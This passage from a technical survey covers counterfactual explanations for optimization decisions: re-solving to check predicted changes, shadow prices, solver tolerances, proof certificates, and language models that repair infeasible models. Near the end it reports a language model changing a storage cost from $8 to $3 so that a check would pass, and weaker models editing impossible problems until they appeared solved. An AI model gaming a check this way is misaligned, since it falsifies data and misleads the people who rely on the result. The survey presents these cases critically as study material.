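However, these conditions multiply unknown data by unknown quantities. In the food-basket model, for instance, the protein content of the beans and the amount to buy may both be unknown. Multiplying two unknowns makes the problem non-convex, so a solver can return an answer that no small adjustment improves even though a much better one exists. The valid changes may also form separate regions, as they do for A's price in GRANTS.

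In a 2024 version of their paper, Kurtz and colleagues searched for counterfactuals for food suppliers in the Syrian data. When only prices could change, finding a weak counterfactual took up to a minute. When each supplier could also change the nutrients in its products, every search reached the one-hour limit. Different accuracy settings in the solver sometimes led to very different answers, and some of these failed when the researchers checked them. They suspect the open sets caused this.

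They therefore propose a third type, the *relative counterfactual*, which requires only that some solution meets the request at a cost no higher than a set multiple of the present optimum. The solution does not have to be optimal after the change, so there is no inner optimization problem. In many cases, the remaining products of unknowns can also be removed by treating "protein from beans" as one unknown instead of multiplying protein content by quantity. This works if no quantity can be negative and the data for each item can change independently of the others.

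On 98 standard linear programs, this method never reached its half-hour limit. For the largest, it took about 5 seconds on average, while a direct formulation with the products left in took between 95 and 203 seconds. The two measured distance slightly differently, since the faster one gives less weight to changes in products that the solution uses little of.

The disadvantage is that a relative counterfactual does not predict what the solver will do. In a small version of the food problem, a supplier who had sold nothing asked how to sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. The relative counterfactual cut her price for wheat from 500 to 29. The buyer could then have bought her beans and rice without spending more than before, but the solver's solution included only wheat from her. The weak counterfactual cut her price for beans from 1,434 to 150 and for rice from 1,336 to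 75. This produced a tie, and the solver still chose her competitor.

### Inferring constraints from decisions

Most inverse optimization keeps the constraints fixed. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) says that methods for inferring constraints have received little attention. Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, note that most existing methods recover only the limits, not the coefficients that multiply the variables.

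Their own method recovers coefficients for linear programs. A solution can be optimal for some objective if it lies on the boundary of the feasible region, where at least one constraint is met exactly. So for each constraint, the method computes how close the permitted coefficients can bring it to the given solution, then picks the constraint that comes closest. This replaces a hard non-convex problem with one easy problem per constraint.

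This method is of limited use for explaining a refusal. It requires a complete target solution, whereas C's people would accept any plan that includes C. It also involves choosing the objective to suit the constraint, but the fund will keep using the objective it already has.

People usually use such methods to estimate data they cannot see, such as the limits on a competitor's production. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) does this from many past decisions when the objective is known. An outsider without access to the fund's model could use such a method to guess the fund's rules. The fund already knows its rules and only needs to find which change to them would matter.

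### Faster methods and what they miss

Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, explain why a network operator passed over a cheap generator. Their explanations change only the demand for electricity. In one example with five locations, the cheapest generator ran at 234 megawatts although it could produce 500, and the question is why it did not supply at least 400. It would have done so if demand at one location had been 190 megawatts instead of 140. The extra demand would have relieved a congested line, though not the one that appeared, from the usual sensitivity figures, to be the main bottleneck.

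Operators solve nearly the same problem many times a day, and Fritz and Bukhsh use the past solutions to find counterfactuals faster. If a generator was on at a certain hour in every past solution, their program assumes that it will also be on in the counterfactual, which leaves fewer combinations to search. They report large speedups, and explanations for some cases that exact methods could not handle. But explaining an unusual outcome may require a combination that has never occurred, and the program can then miss the nearest change, or find none when one exists.

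Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, give a more general method that also allows several constraints to change. They prove that, under mild conditions, the nearest change either leaves each constraint as it was or moves it to where some solution meets it exactly. For example, when C asks for 4, A and C use up the fund exactly. If the set of valid changes is open, the nearest point may lie just outside it, as a fund of 10 does.

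Their method searches for such points as follows:

1. Generate random data near the present data, and use the solver to find out which versions meet the request. If none do, search further away.
2. Train a decision tree to separate the versions that work from those that don't, using questions of the form "is this solution still feasible?"
3. For each branch of the tree that contains working versions, compute the nearest data that belong to it.
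4. Check the results with the solver, and move those that work as close to the present data as possible.

They compared it with the exact algorithm on 159 of the weight problems with 10 to 40 items.

| | Exact algorithm | Decision-tree method |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of change | 36 | 37 |
| Median time | 989 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Found by this method only | 13 problems | 2 problems |

The medians cover the 125 problems that both methods answered. On these problems, the faster method's results were nearly as good as the exact algorithm's, though they were worse when the smallest change was large. The comparison also slightly favours the faster method, because it could use fractions while the exact algorithm was restricted to whole numbers.

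Goerigk and colleagues had no exact results to compare with for problems with several changeable constraints. They asked 100 questions about where to open facilities for 50 customers, allowing demands and capacities to change by up to 100%, and found a counterfactual for 82 of them. A simpler method with an ordinary decision tree did slightly better, in much less time, on questions about why a site had not opened, but the new method found much smaller changes on questions about why a site had opened.

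For the other 18 questions, the method found no counterfactual, although one must exist for each because values can change by up to 100%. If all demand falls to zero, it is optimal to leave every site closed. If every other site loses its capacity and the remaining demand fits the site in question, that site has to open. The method also cannot prove that no permitted change works, so when it gives a person no answer, a small change might still have worked. The exact algorithm proved this for 250 of its 960 questions, but only for small problems with one changeable constraint.

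## Re-running the solver to check a predicted change

Goerigk and colleagues end their search by running the solver on each candidate change, because the decision tree behind the candidates can be wrong. The same check works for a change from any source, including a guess:

1. Take a clean copy of the forward problem, with the data from the time of the decision. Solve it once and confirm that the original decision comes back.
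2. Write down what the changed problem should return.
3. Make the proposed change, and no other.
4. Solve the changed problem and compare the result with the prediction.

A clean copy leaves out everything that the search for an explanation added, such as slack variables, query constraints or bounds on the objective. Gurobi computes a fingerprint for each model, so comparing fingerprints shows whether the copy matches the original. Step 3 follows from the definition that Korikov and colleagues use, which includes the condition that "the rest of the world had remained unchanged".

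### Leaving the choice to the solver

The copy must also allow plans that leave out the request. Many methods for finding a change add the request as a constraint, such as C = 1. If that constraint is still there during the check, the solver can only return plans that include C. The check would then pass even if nothing had been changed, because the solver would return B and C.

In BOOKING, the claim is only that a booking exists. The group's demands are constraints of the forward problem, so they stay in force. To test "start at 8:00 and pay 60 euros", we change (b) to a start no earlier than 8:00 and (e) to a cost of at most 60 euros, and keep the rest. The solver returns a booking from 8:00 to 14:00. If several groups were competing for the machine, this result would show only that the group could have that slot, not that the solver would assign it to them.

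### Four predictions that fail or mislead

| Proposed change | Reason to expect success | What the solver returns |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 8:00 | Six hours then fit before 14:00 | No booking |
| Raise C's value to 8 | C then has the best value per unit of cost | A and B, worth 15 |
| Raise C's value to 9 | The best plan with C is then worth 15 | A and B, or B and C |
| Raise the fund from 10 to 12 | The shadow price predicts a gain of 2.8 | A and C, a gain of 1 |

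Starting at 8:00 resolves the time conflict but not the price conflict. After the check fails, the solver can extract the conflict that the proposal left unresolved, {a, e}.

At a value of 8, C offers 1.6 points per unit of money, while A and B offer 1.5 each. But B and C together are worth only 14 and leave one unit unspent. Ranking by ratio doesn't account for how well the projects fit the fund. The same thing happened in the ten-item problem of Engelhardt and colleagues, where the solver had to reach a minimum weight at the lowest cost. Item 3 provided more weight per unit of cost than item 0 (0.72 units against 0.57), but needed a larger change to be selected (64 units against 44).

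At a value of 9, the two best plans tie, so a single run may seem to confirm or refute the prediction. The prediction about the fund fails for a different reason, related to where the figure of 2.8 comes from.

### Shadow prices

The *shadow price* of a constraint in a linear program is the rate at which the best objective value changes as the constraint's limit rises. If the shadow price is y and the limit rises by a small amount Δb, the best objective value changes by y × Δb. Linear programming solvers usually compute shadow prices along with the solution, so it seems possible to use them to answer "what if?" questions without solving again.

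The modelling guide from software maker AIMMS (2018) gives the example of a company that makes two kinds of potato chips and has 330 minutes of packing time. Its maximum profit is $190, and the shadow price of packing time is $0.33 a minute. Solving again with 331 minutes gives $190.33, and with 332 minutes $190.67, as predicted.

Such a price has a *valid range*, within which the same constraints continue to determine the solution. The range for packing time is 270 to 480 minutes. Beyond 480, frying time is the bottleneck, so more packing time doesn't improve the result. The predictions also assume that only one limit changes at a time.

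GRANTS isn't a linear program, because the fund can't pay for part of a project. Its *linear relaxation* lets A, B and C take any value from 0 to 1. With a fund of 10, its optimal solution also funds A and B in full. Any extra money goes to C, at 7/5 = 1.4 points per unit, so the shadow price for an increase is 1.4. This price is valid for funds from 10 to 15.

| Fund | Value in the relaxation | True value |
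|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 11 | 16.4 | 16 |
| 12 | 17.8 | 16 |
| 14 | 20.6 | 16 |
| 15 | 22 | 22 |

The shadow price gives the right value for the relaxation throughout this range, but for the real fund it does so only at the two ends. AIMMS's guide leaves shadow prices out when examining solutions to integer programs because AIMMS considers them of such limited use there.

When the fund is exactly 10, the relaxation also has no unique price. Shrinking the fund loses 1.5 points per unit, because A or B has to be cut, while enlarging it gains only 1.4. The rates differ because 10 units exactly pay for A and B. Such a solution is *degenerate*, meaning that more constraints hold exactly than are needed to determine it. Any price from 1.4 to 1.5 then satisfies the optimality conditions. If the solver reports 1.5, the predicted gain from two more units is 3 instead of 2.8.

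*Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) notes that real problems are often degenerate and that conventional software can then give misleading output. Koltai and Tatay (2011) found that most linear programming software has this problem, and illustrated it with a production plan.

Even a correct shadow price wouldn't answer C's question, because it predicts the total value and not who gets a grant. With a fund of 12, the relaxation keeps A and B and gives C two fifths of the money it requested, while the real fund pays for A and C and drops B.

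### Testing for ties

Engelhardt and colleagues give a test for each kind of counterfactual. For a weak one, they solve the changed problem twice, once as it stands and once with the request added as a constraint. If the best values are equal, some optimal solution meets the request. For a strong one, they also solve the changed problem with the request ruled out. With whole-number data, the best value in that third run must be at least 1 worse than in the first two.

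| C's value | Best plan | Best plan with C | Best plan without C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 15 | Not a counterfactual |
| 9 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Weak |
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 15 | Strong |

Enforcing the request isn't circular here, because the test compares values and ignores whether the enforced plan includes C, which it must.

Every plan either includes C or doesn't, so the best value overall is the better of the best values with and without C. The unconstrained run is therefore redundant in theory, but it is the only one that repeats what the fund actually does. If its value doesn't match the better of the other two, there is an error in the model or the solver.

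In the run without C, the solver can also just check whether any plan is worth at least 16, instead of finding the best one. If it finds such a plan, the change is not a strong counterfactual. If it proves that none exists, C is guaranteed a grant.

When a request has several parts, the constraint that excludes it should rule out only plans that satisfy the whole request. For "both B and C", that constraint is B + C ≤ 1. Setting both to 0 would also rule out plans that include just one of the projects. More complicated requests may need extra yes/no variables to express "at least one of these conditions fails".

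### Testing each part of the change

A change can work and still include something unnecessary. To find out, we undo one part at a time and solve again. For "start at 8:00 and pay 60 euros", there are two such runs:

- With the start back at 9:00, only five hours remain before 14:00, so there is no booking.
- With the budget back at 50 euros, six hours cost too much, so there is again no booking.

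Both parts are necessary. The amounts can be tested in the same way. A budget of 59 euros isn't enough, and 9:00 is the next possible starting time after 8:00, so neither concession can be smaller while the other stays the same.

For demands like these, undoing one part at a time is enough, as it is for any minimal correction. This check can fail for changes to a problem's data. Suppose someone proposes cutting the GRANTS fund to 5, which gets C a grant. A smaller cut, to 9, also gets C a grant, but going back one step from 5 doesn't reveal this, because C gets no grant at 6.

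These tests also don't show that a change is the *smallest*. Starting earlier and paying more passes them, even though it changes two demands and running for five hours would change only one.

### Doing too much or too little

People rarely make exactly the change that an explanation describes. Overshooting is safe where monotonicity holds, as it does for the value of a project in a grant application. If project C's team aims for 10 points and gets 12, they don't need to check again.

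The size of the fund does not have this property. C gets a grant if the fund shrinks to 9, but not if it shrinks to 8. When no theorem covers the change, the solver has to check each amount separately, or the explanation should give the exact figure and warn that a larger change may not work.

Falling short can be worse than doing nothing. A group that reorganizes its morning to start at 8:00 but cannot find another ten euros has gone to that trouble and still gets no booking. The runs that undo one part at a time already cover this case. If those runs fail, the explanation should make clear that the change only works as a whole. If C's people reach 9 instead of 10, they end up in a tie.

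### Effects on others

The check returns a complete solution, and comparing it with the original shows who else would be affected. In GRANTS, C's grant usually comes at another project's expense:

| Change | New plan | Who loses a grant |
|---|---|---|
| C's value rises to 10 | B and C | A |
| C asks for 4 instead of 5 | A and C | B |
| The fund rises to 11 | A and C | B |
| The fund rises to 15 | A, B and C | Nobody |

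The fund's managers might add one unit of money to support C and only later notice that B has lost its grant. If several plans are optimal, one run may show a loss that another optimal plan would avoid. To check whether B has to lose its grant, we can require both B and C and solve again. With a fund of 11, the best plan that includes both is worth 13, compared with 16 without that requirement, so the solver will drop B.

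Side effects can be large even when the change is small. When Engelhardt and colleagues changed resource weights to keep a path away from a certain node, about half of the new paths differed only slightly from the old ones, and the other half were completely different.

### How the check itself can mislead

A solver that runs out of time may have found a solution without proving it optimal, or found no solution. For BOOKING, any booking it finds shows that the change works. For GRANTS, a plan that includes C doesn't show this unless it is proved optimal, because a better plan without C may exist. If the solver has found nothing, the result is "unknown", and reporting it as "impossible" gives the person a false answer.

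The solver can also stop early because of its *optimality gap*, the allowed difference between the solution it has and the best that might still exist. According to Gurobi's *subtleties and limitations*, a gap above zero allows the solver to declare a solution optimal when better ones exist. With a gap of 10%, it could accept B and C at 14 instead of A and B at 15, and the prediction that 8 points are enough would pass. Much smaller gaps can matter in larger problems. If the total value is 100,000, a gap of 0.01% is 10 points, which may be more than the margin by which a project missed out.

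Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they accept constraint violations within a small tolerance. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default allows an error of 0.000001 in a constraint and treats a number within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole.

Such small errors can change an explanation. To find the lowest-weight correction for BOOKING, we used the constraint 10h ≤ 50 + 50y_e, where the yes/no variable y_e switches off the budget. A careless modeller might write 1,000,000 instead of the second 50. The solver could then set y_e to 0.00001, which counts as 0 but raises the budget to 60 euros. With the weights from that example, it would report that finishing at 15:00 is enough and that the budget need not change. The check catches this error because a clean copy has no switches, so the budget is still 50 euros and six hours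 cost 60.

Tolerances can also affect the check. Gurobi gives the example of a model that requires x to be at most 0 and also at least 0.0000000001. No such number exists, but the solver can accept 0. In a less obvious example, one algorithm can report a model as feasible while another reports it as infeasible. *State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* reports a real case in which the default setup of the solver SCIP returned a "solution" to a problem that has none. The problem had 52 yes/no variables and one equation, with a right-hand side of 5,842,800.

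Counterfactuals are especially prone to such errors because the smallest change that works lies right where the decision flips. Gurobi advises tightening the tolerance to 0.000000001 and solving again if a result looks doubtful. Whole-number data with a margin of at least 1, as in the test for strong counterfactuals, make these errors much less likely. For other data, the recommended change can be slightly larger than the minimum, provided that overshooting is safe.

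A solver's *random seed* is a number that influences the order in which it searches. Gurobi always returns the same result for the same model, settings, computer and version, so repeating an unchanged check gives the same answer even if that answer depends on a tie. According to Gurobi, changing the seed, or merely listing the projects in a different order, can lead to a different optimal solution. Trying several seeds may reveal a tie but can't rule one out, whereas the run without C can. Time limits in seconds can also change the result, because the solver gets less done on a busy computer. Gurobi offers a limit on the amount of work instead.

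To explain a past decision, the solver should use the data from the time of that decision, but advice for someone who wants to apply again needs a second check with current data. Suppose a new project that costs 10 and is worth 17 has since joined GRANTS. Raising C's value to 10 would have won C a grant in the last round, but the solver would now fund the new project alone.

### Checking the answer without trusting the solver

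A claim that a solution exists is easy to verify without a solver. A short program, or a person working by hand, can put the solution's values into the original constraints and check that each one holds. For example, a booking from 8:00 to 14:00 lasts six hours, costs 60 euros and ends on time.

A claim that *no* solution exists, or that none is better, needs a proof. For "start at 8:00", the proof is one line: six hours at 10 euros cost at least 60 euros, and the budget is 50. Proving that no plan with C is worth more than 13 takes a little longer:

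1. Paying for C leaves 5 units, so 6A + 4B ≤ 5.
2. B cannot be negative, so 6A ≤ 5, which means A ≤ 5/6.
3. A is a whole number, so A ≤ 0.
4. B is at most 1, so 9A + 6B + 7 ≤ 13.

*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced a format for such proofs, now known as VIPR. Each line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, so people can write their own checkers without knowing how solvers work. The three kinds of step allowed are adding up multiples of known inequalities, rounding as in step 3, and splitting the problem into cases. Under the definition in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023), a valid certificate must contain a solution that reaches the claimed value and a derivation showing that no solution is better. If the claim is infeasibility, the derivation must end in a contradiction.

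Other formats turn a proof of optimality into a proof of infeasibility. In VeriPB, a format for problems with yes/no variables, the solver records its solution and adds a constraint that only a better solution can satisfy. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that if this constraint leads to a contradiction, the recorded solution was optimal.

These proofs cover one answer at a time because solvers are too large to prove correct as a whole, as *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) points out. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of SCIP that combines VIPR certificates with exact arithmetic, which needs no tolerances. This version is about ten times slower than the default. Of 350 test runs that at least one version could finish within two hours, the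 default version finished 342 and the exact one 161. The certificate also omits *presolving*, the stage in which SCIP simplifies the problem before the main search, so checking the proof of optimality could miss an error there.

Exact results take less computation for linear programs, because a solver can work in floating-point arithmetic and then check the result exactly, using a dual solution as the proof. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) does this and increases the precision when necessary.

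*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) reports such errors in tests of algorithms like the one that finds a smallest correction by repeatedly hitting all known conflicts. If the solver wrongly declares a hitting set optimal, the correction may not be the smallest. The researchers ran the algorithms on 1,786 problems, with an hour for each, and checked the results with VeriPB proofs. Gurobi wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four problems. SCIP's exact mode avoids rounding errors but still gave four wrong results.

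The algorithm solved 951 problems with Gurobi alone, while the best version that could produce complete proofs solved 746. Producing the proofs reduced this to 741 and made a typical run about 11% slower. Checking a proof typically took almost six times as long as solving the problem, and the checker finished 712 of the proofs within ten hours. This would be excessive for an ordinary booking, but it makes more sense when a wrong refusal would cause serious harm and the person affected has no reason to trust the organisation's software.

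The checker is much smaller than a solver, but it can have errors too. Hojny and colleagues mention a formally verified checker for VIPR certificates, meaning one with a computer-checked proof of correctness. *PBLean* (2026) also proves that the constraints correctly express the original problem, once someone has stated that problem in the proof language Lean. Neither kind of proof covers the translation from ordinary words to a formal statement. *RPX* (2026), which certifies that two versions of a model are related as claimed, also leaves that translation to be validated separately.

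### When re-solving is worth the time

Some methods already include this check. The cutting-plane algorithm, for example, ends by solving the forward problem with the new weights, so running the solver again would repeat its last step.

| Source of the change | Existing guarantee | What re-solving adds |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for minimal corrections | Its solver calls show that the correction works and has no unnecessary part | A test of the code |
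| Formula for one project's value | A proof that the request will tie | A test of the code, and of whether the tie matters |
| Cutting planes, run to the end | The last subproblem was the check | A test of the code |
| Cutting planes, stopped early | None | The first real test |
| Ratio, shadow price or guess | None | The first real test |

These guarantees assume that the solver's answers were correct and that the program follows the published algorithm. Testing the code can still be useful, especially against the system that makes the real decisions. Suppose the explanation program reads a price in cents as if it were in euros. A check that builds its model with the same program will repeat the error and pass, but the real system will refuse the request.

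Checking a predicted change usually takes little computation compared with searching for one, because it needs only two or three runs of the forward problem. Korikov and Beck's 12-job schedules took far longer to explain than to make, so skipping the check would save almost no time.

The number of runs matters more when the forward problem takes hours to solve. A full test of a two-part change needs six runs: one on the original data, three to check for ties, and two that each undo one part. The unconstrained run on the changed problem should come early, because if it proves that the best plan is worth more than any plan with the request, the proposal has failed and the other tests are unnecessary. If there is time for only one more run, the one without the request is the most useful, since it shows whether the person can rely on the result.

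## Language models that propose changes and solvers that test them

The methods described so far need someone who can write constraints, interpret a conflict and choose a change. Language models can now do all three, though not reliably. They translate requests into constraints, suggest repairs when the solver finds a conflict, and explain the result in ordinary words. Because their suggestions are often wrong, a solver has to test them.

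### The loop

*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement. A language model writes a program, a separate environment runs it, and a controller decides what to send back and when to stop. For an impossible request, the loop works as follows:

1. The solver reports that the constraints are infeasible and returns a minimal conflict.
2. The language model receives the conflict together with the request in words, and proposes a change.
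3. The controller applies the change and runs the solver again.
4. The result, which is either a solution or another conflict, goes back to the language model.

The loop ends when the solver finds a solution, the language model concludes that the request is impossible, or the turns run out.

In BOOKING, the solver might first return the conflict between (a), the six hours, and (e), the 50-euro limit. The language model proposes raising the limit to 60 euros. The solver still finds no booking and returns a conflict between (a), (b) and (c). The language model then proposes a start at 8:00, and the solver returns a booking from 8:00 to 14:00.

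If the language model had instead responded to the second conflict by cutting the run to five hours, the higher budget would have become unnecessary. The controller should therefore finish by undoing each part of the change in turn to check whether it is still needed.

| Step | Who does it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the request | Language model | It omits, adds or misstates a constraint |
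| Solve and extract a conflict | Solver | It runs out of time, makes a rounding error, or returns one conflict of several |
| Propose a change | Language model | It changes a fixed constraint, or changes more than necessary |
| Apply the change | Controller | It keeps an earlier change that is no longer needed, or stops too soon |
| Phrase the answer | Language model | It leaves out a reason, connects reasons wrongly, or accepts a false premise |

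Running the solver again shows whether a proposed change restores feasibility, but not whether the program correctly translates the mathematical model. *ORSMT* (2026) gives an example about transport by boat, plane, train and truck. The mathematical model required at least as many planes as boats, while the program required at least as many boats as planes. The program's solution was optimal under both, so it passed the checks. Anyone who asked about a plan with more planes than boats would have got a wrong answer.

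### A faulty translation or an impossible request?

When the solver reports that a language model's constraints are infeasible, either the model mistranslated the request and the constraints need correcting, or the request is impossible and the reason needs explaining.

Xie (2026) draws this distinction in *ORPilot*, but the system described there does not yet make it. ORPilot interviews a business user, asks for the necessary data, and writes and runs a solver program. If the solver reports an error or finds the constraints infeasible, ORPilot asks the language model to revise the program. This works when the program is wrong. When the user's own constraints contradict one another, no faithful revision can succeed, and the user eventually gets a failure message that gives no reason.

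Xie proposes adding a classifier to decide whether a retry makes sense. If the request is impossible, a second component would extract a minimal conflict and explain, for example, that weekly production capacity is too low for the minimum demand in week 3. Xie's tests don't show how well this would work, because the three large business problems all had solutions and the tests on one academic collection skipped infeasible problems.

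*From Errors to Proofs* tests a similar idea. A language model receives the conflicting constraints from its own program and can correct one that misstates the problem. If every constraint is faithful to the problem, the model can leave the program unchanged, and the system then reports that the request is impossible.

Of the 77 problems, 14 were impossible. The weaker of two language models kept editing until it had "solved" 11 of these (79%) when given only the solver's error message, but only one (7%) when given the minimal conflict. The effect is large, but the sample is small. The stronger model invented no solutions in either version of the loop.

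In one example, the language model's first program for a roster of six workers over five days had no solution, although the problem did. Seven constraints conflicted: the staffing requirement for the last day and the limits on how much each of the six could work. The language model identified its staffing requirement as stricter than the one in the text, relaxed it, and got a valid roster.

A conflict narrows the search for a mistake, but the language model still has to compare each constraint with the original text. On scheduling problems, which require counting workers across shifts, all of the stronger model's first translations failed, and repair fixed only a third of them. Over all 77 problems, the same model was correct more often when it reasoned step by step without a solver (98.7%) than when it used the solver with conflict-based repair (89.6%). For problems this small, the solver's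 main benefit is that it can prove its answers.

A wrong program that has a solution is harder to catch because it never triggers a retry. Xie reports that most of ORPilot's failures on three academic collections were programs like this. In preliminary experiments, adding a second language model to review the solutions caused more problems than it solved, because the reviewer can also reject correct answers.

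*A²utoLPBench* (2026) had better results with newer models, including DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2.5. One language model wrote the program and another criticized it. In all four configurations tested on one collection of problems, the loop corrected at least as many answers as it spoiled. In one problem, the critic flagged an equality that could not hold because the total surplus was 674 units and the total deficit was 398. The first model replaced it with an inequality and got the right answer.

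People can also supply the missing information by rejecting bad solutions, without having to say what is wrong with the model. *TACIT* (2026) combines a language model with optimization to find constraints that separate the solutions users accepted from those they rejected. Its tests cover 38 kinds of modelling error in nine classes of problem, and the repaired models also worked on new data.

### Repairing supply-chain models

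In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) tested how well language models use a solver's feedback. They generated 976 faulty planning problems for supply chains with two to five stages, from factory to shop. In each problem, the solver chooses how much each stage orders over 12 to 24 periods to minimize the total cost of storage and late deliveries.

The researchers started with problems that had a solution, tightened some limits, and added one of ten types of error to each problem. They then used the Gurobi solver to confirm that the error made the problem infeasible and that a known correction worked. The exception was an error in storage costs, which left the problem feasible but made its solution nonsensical.

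A language model received the faulty program, a description of the intended problem, and a minimal conflict, which averaged 12 constraints. In each of up to 20 turns, it could query the solver, drop or relax a constraint, or change a number, and it then received the solver's result.

Once the problem was feasible, a program checked whether the solution made business sense. For example, stock levels should not swing wildly, and the shop should not hold nearly all the stock when storage is cheaper elsewhere. If the solution failed this check, the language model received an explanation and had up to three rounds to fix the problem.

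Ao and colleagues tested 22 general language models on 284 of the problems. They used the other 692 to train pairs of 8-billion-parameter models, with one model in each pair restoring feasibility and the other making the solution sensible.

| Language model | Feasible | Feasible and sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 general models | 27.6% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 42.2% |
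| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9% | 42.2% |
| Trained pair based on Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 80.3% |
| Trained pair based on Qwen3-8B | 97.2% | 81.7% |

The average success rate, already low at 27.6%, is inflated. Thirty of the 284 test problems had the storage-cost error, which left them feasible from the start, so they count as successes in the first column unless a model made them infeasible. Without them, the average would be about 19%.

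The small models first learned from 696 successful repairs by larger models, then from their own attempts, with a reward when the solver found a solution. They received extra reward for changing constraints that belonged to the true conflict. The training problems contained the same ten types of error as the test, though in different supply chains. The results show that practice with a solver helps a lot with familiar errors, but they are weaker evidence that it helps with new ones.

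Ao and colleagues compared language models only with each other. Adding slack variables to every constraint and variable bound would restore feasibility in any of these problems without a language model. Finding the change that corrects the actual mistake is harder, and it would be useful to know how often the slack-variable method does that.

The next table shows how often repairs were both feasible and sensible for each type of error.

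| Planted error | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand too high | 7% | 0% | 85% |
| Wrong delivery time | 42% | 7% | 65% |
| Impossible stock level | 73% | 63% | 97% |
| Capacity too low | 39% | 7% | 61% |
| Wrong storage costs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forced growth in orders | 7% | 61% | 89% |
| Wrong share of an order arrives | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| Reversed sign in demand | 36% | 60% | 88% |
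| Minimum order above supply | 57% | 57% | 96% |
| Demand from the wrong period | 7% | 23% | 87% |

The general models did well when the conflict pointed directly to the mistake, as with an impossible stock level. They did much worse when an error at one stage caused conflicts at others. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same overall score but did well on different kinds of errors, so a single score is a poor guide to which model suits a particular company.

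Advice in the prompt had unpredictable effects. Hints about supply chains raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 30.3% to 37.7% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 42.2% to 18.1%.

All 22 general models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a retest with newer ones. Current models would probably score higher, so the gap between general and trained models may have narrowed.

### Feasible but senseless repairs

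About one in four of the general models' feasible repairs failed the check for business sense. Three of the 22 models account for many of these failures because they often did not follow the required answer format at that stage. The failure rate was about one in eight for the other 19 models and about one in six for the trained Qwen pair.

Ao and colleagues also made the check less strict by switching off any test that a correct repair might fail, so no problem had to pass tests for more than three of the five principles. The test for the *bullwhip effect*, in which small changes in demand cause ever larger swings in orders further up the supply chain, applied to none of the ten error types.

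Their sample transcript shows another weakness. The shop's order capacity was 20 units and average demand was 45, so the language model raised the capacity to 50. The solver found a solution, but it failed the check because the shop, where storage cost $8 a unit, held more stock than the warehouse, where it cost $3. The language model then changed the shop's storage cost to $3, and the solution passed.

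If storage at the shop really cost $8, this change falsified the data to satisfy the test. The check should then have rejected it, because the paper's definition requires costs in the program to match those in the problem description.

The first change would also be questionable outside the experiment. Raising the capacity was correct here because the low value was a planted error. In a real refusal, 20 units might be all the shop can order, and an explanation that assumes 50 would then be useless. The controller can prevent both mistakes by rejecting any change to a fixed constraint or to data that nobody has agreed to question.

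### Several repairs for one delivery plan

A loop that stops at the first repair gives the person only one option. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents MOID, a system that offers several. It plans delivery routes under constraints such as vehicle load, route length and delivery times.

A language model reads a description in words and writes a program that measures how badly a set of routes violates the limits. A search algorithm then looks for routes that are short and violate the limits as little as possible. These aims compete, so the algorithm keeps ten solutions that balance them differently.

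The language model also writes a program that turns each solution into a suggestion. The simpler of two strategies moves each violated limit just far enough to allow the routes. If the limit is 10 units per vehicle and the fullest vehicle carries 14, the program suggests a limit of 14. The other strategy, inverse optimization, also tries to make the routes optimal under the new limits. On 100 solutions with known correct suggestions, the language models wrote correct programs more often with the simpler strategy.

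Li and colleagues compared MOID with OptiChat and ARS on 50 types of infeasible routing problem with 25 locations. OptiChat lets users discuss infeasible models in conversation and uses slack variables to find small changes, while ARS looks for routes that violate the constraints least. Li and colleagues measured how well each system's solutions covered the possible compromises, with a maximum score of 1.21. On the basic problem with load limits, MOID scored 1.09, ARS 0.83 and OptiChat 0.11.

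This comparison favours MOID, because the other two systems aren't designed to find a range of compromises. The test problems were also artificial. In the published examples, the user asks for vehicles that carry at most 0 units or routes with a length of at most 0, and the faults in those requests are obvious without software. The experiments included no dispatchers, so they don't show whether people choose better with ten suggestions.

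### When the language model makes the decision

Some organisations may let a language model decide a case without a solver. If the person asks what would have changed the decision, the model's answer is a prediction about its own behaviour. We test that prediction by giving the model the changed case in a new conversation, where its earlier answers can't influence the result. The new conversation serves the same purpose as a clean copy of a solver's problem.

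Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test in three stages:

1. The language model classifies a text.
2. It edits the text as little as possible so that its own classification would change.
3. It classifies the edited text afresh.

The researchers tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models on two tasks, deciding whether a film review was positive or negative and deciding whether a statement followed from a short text. They used three versions of the instructions, and the table gives the share of edits that changed the classification, averaged over them.

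| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Statements | Llama | 20% | 89% |
| Statements | Qwen | 51% | 94% |

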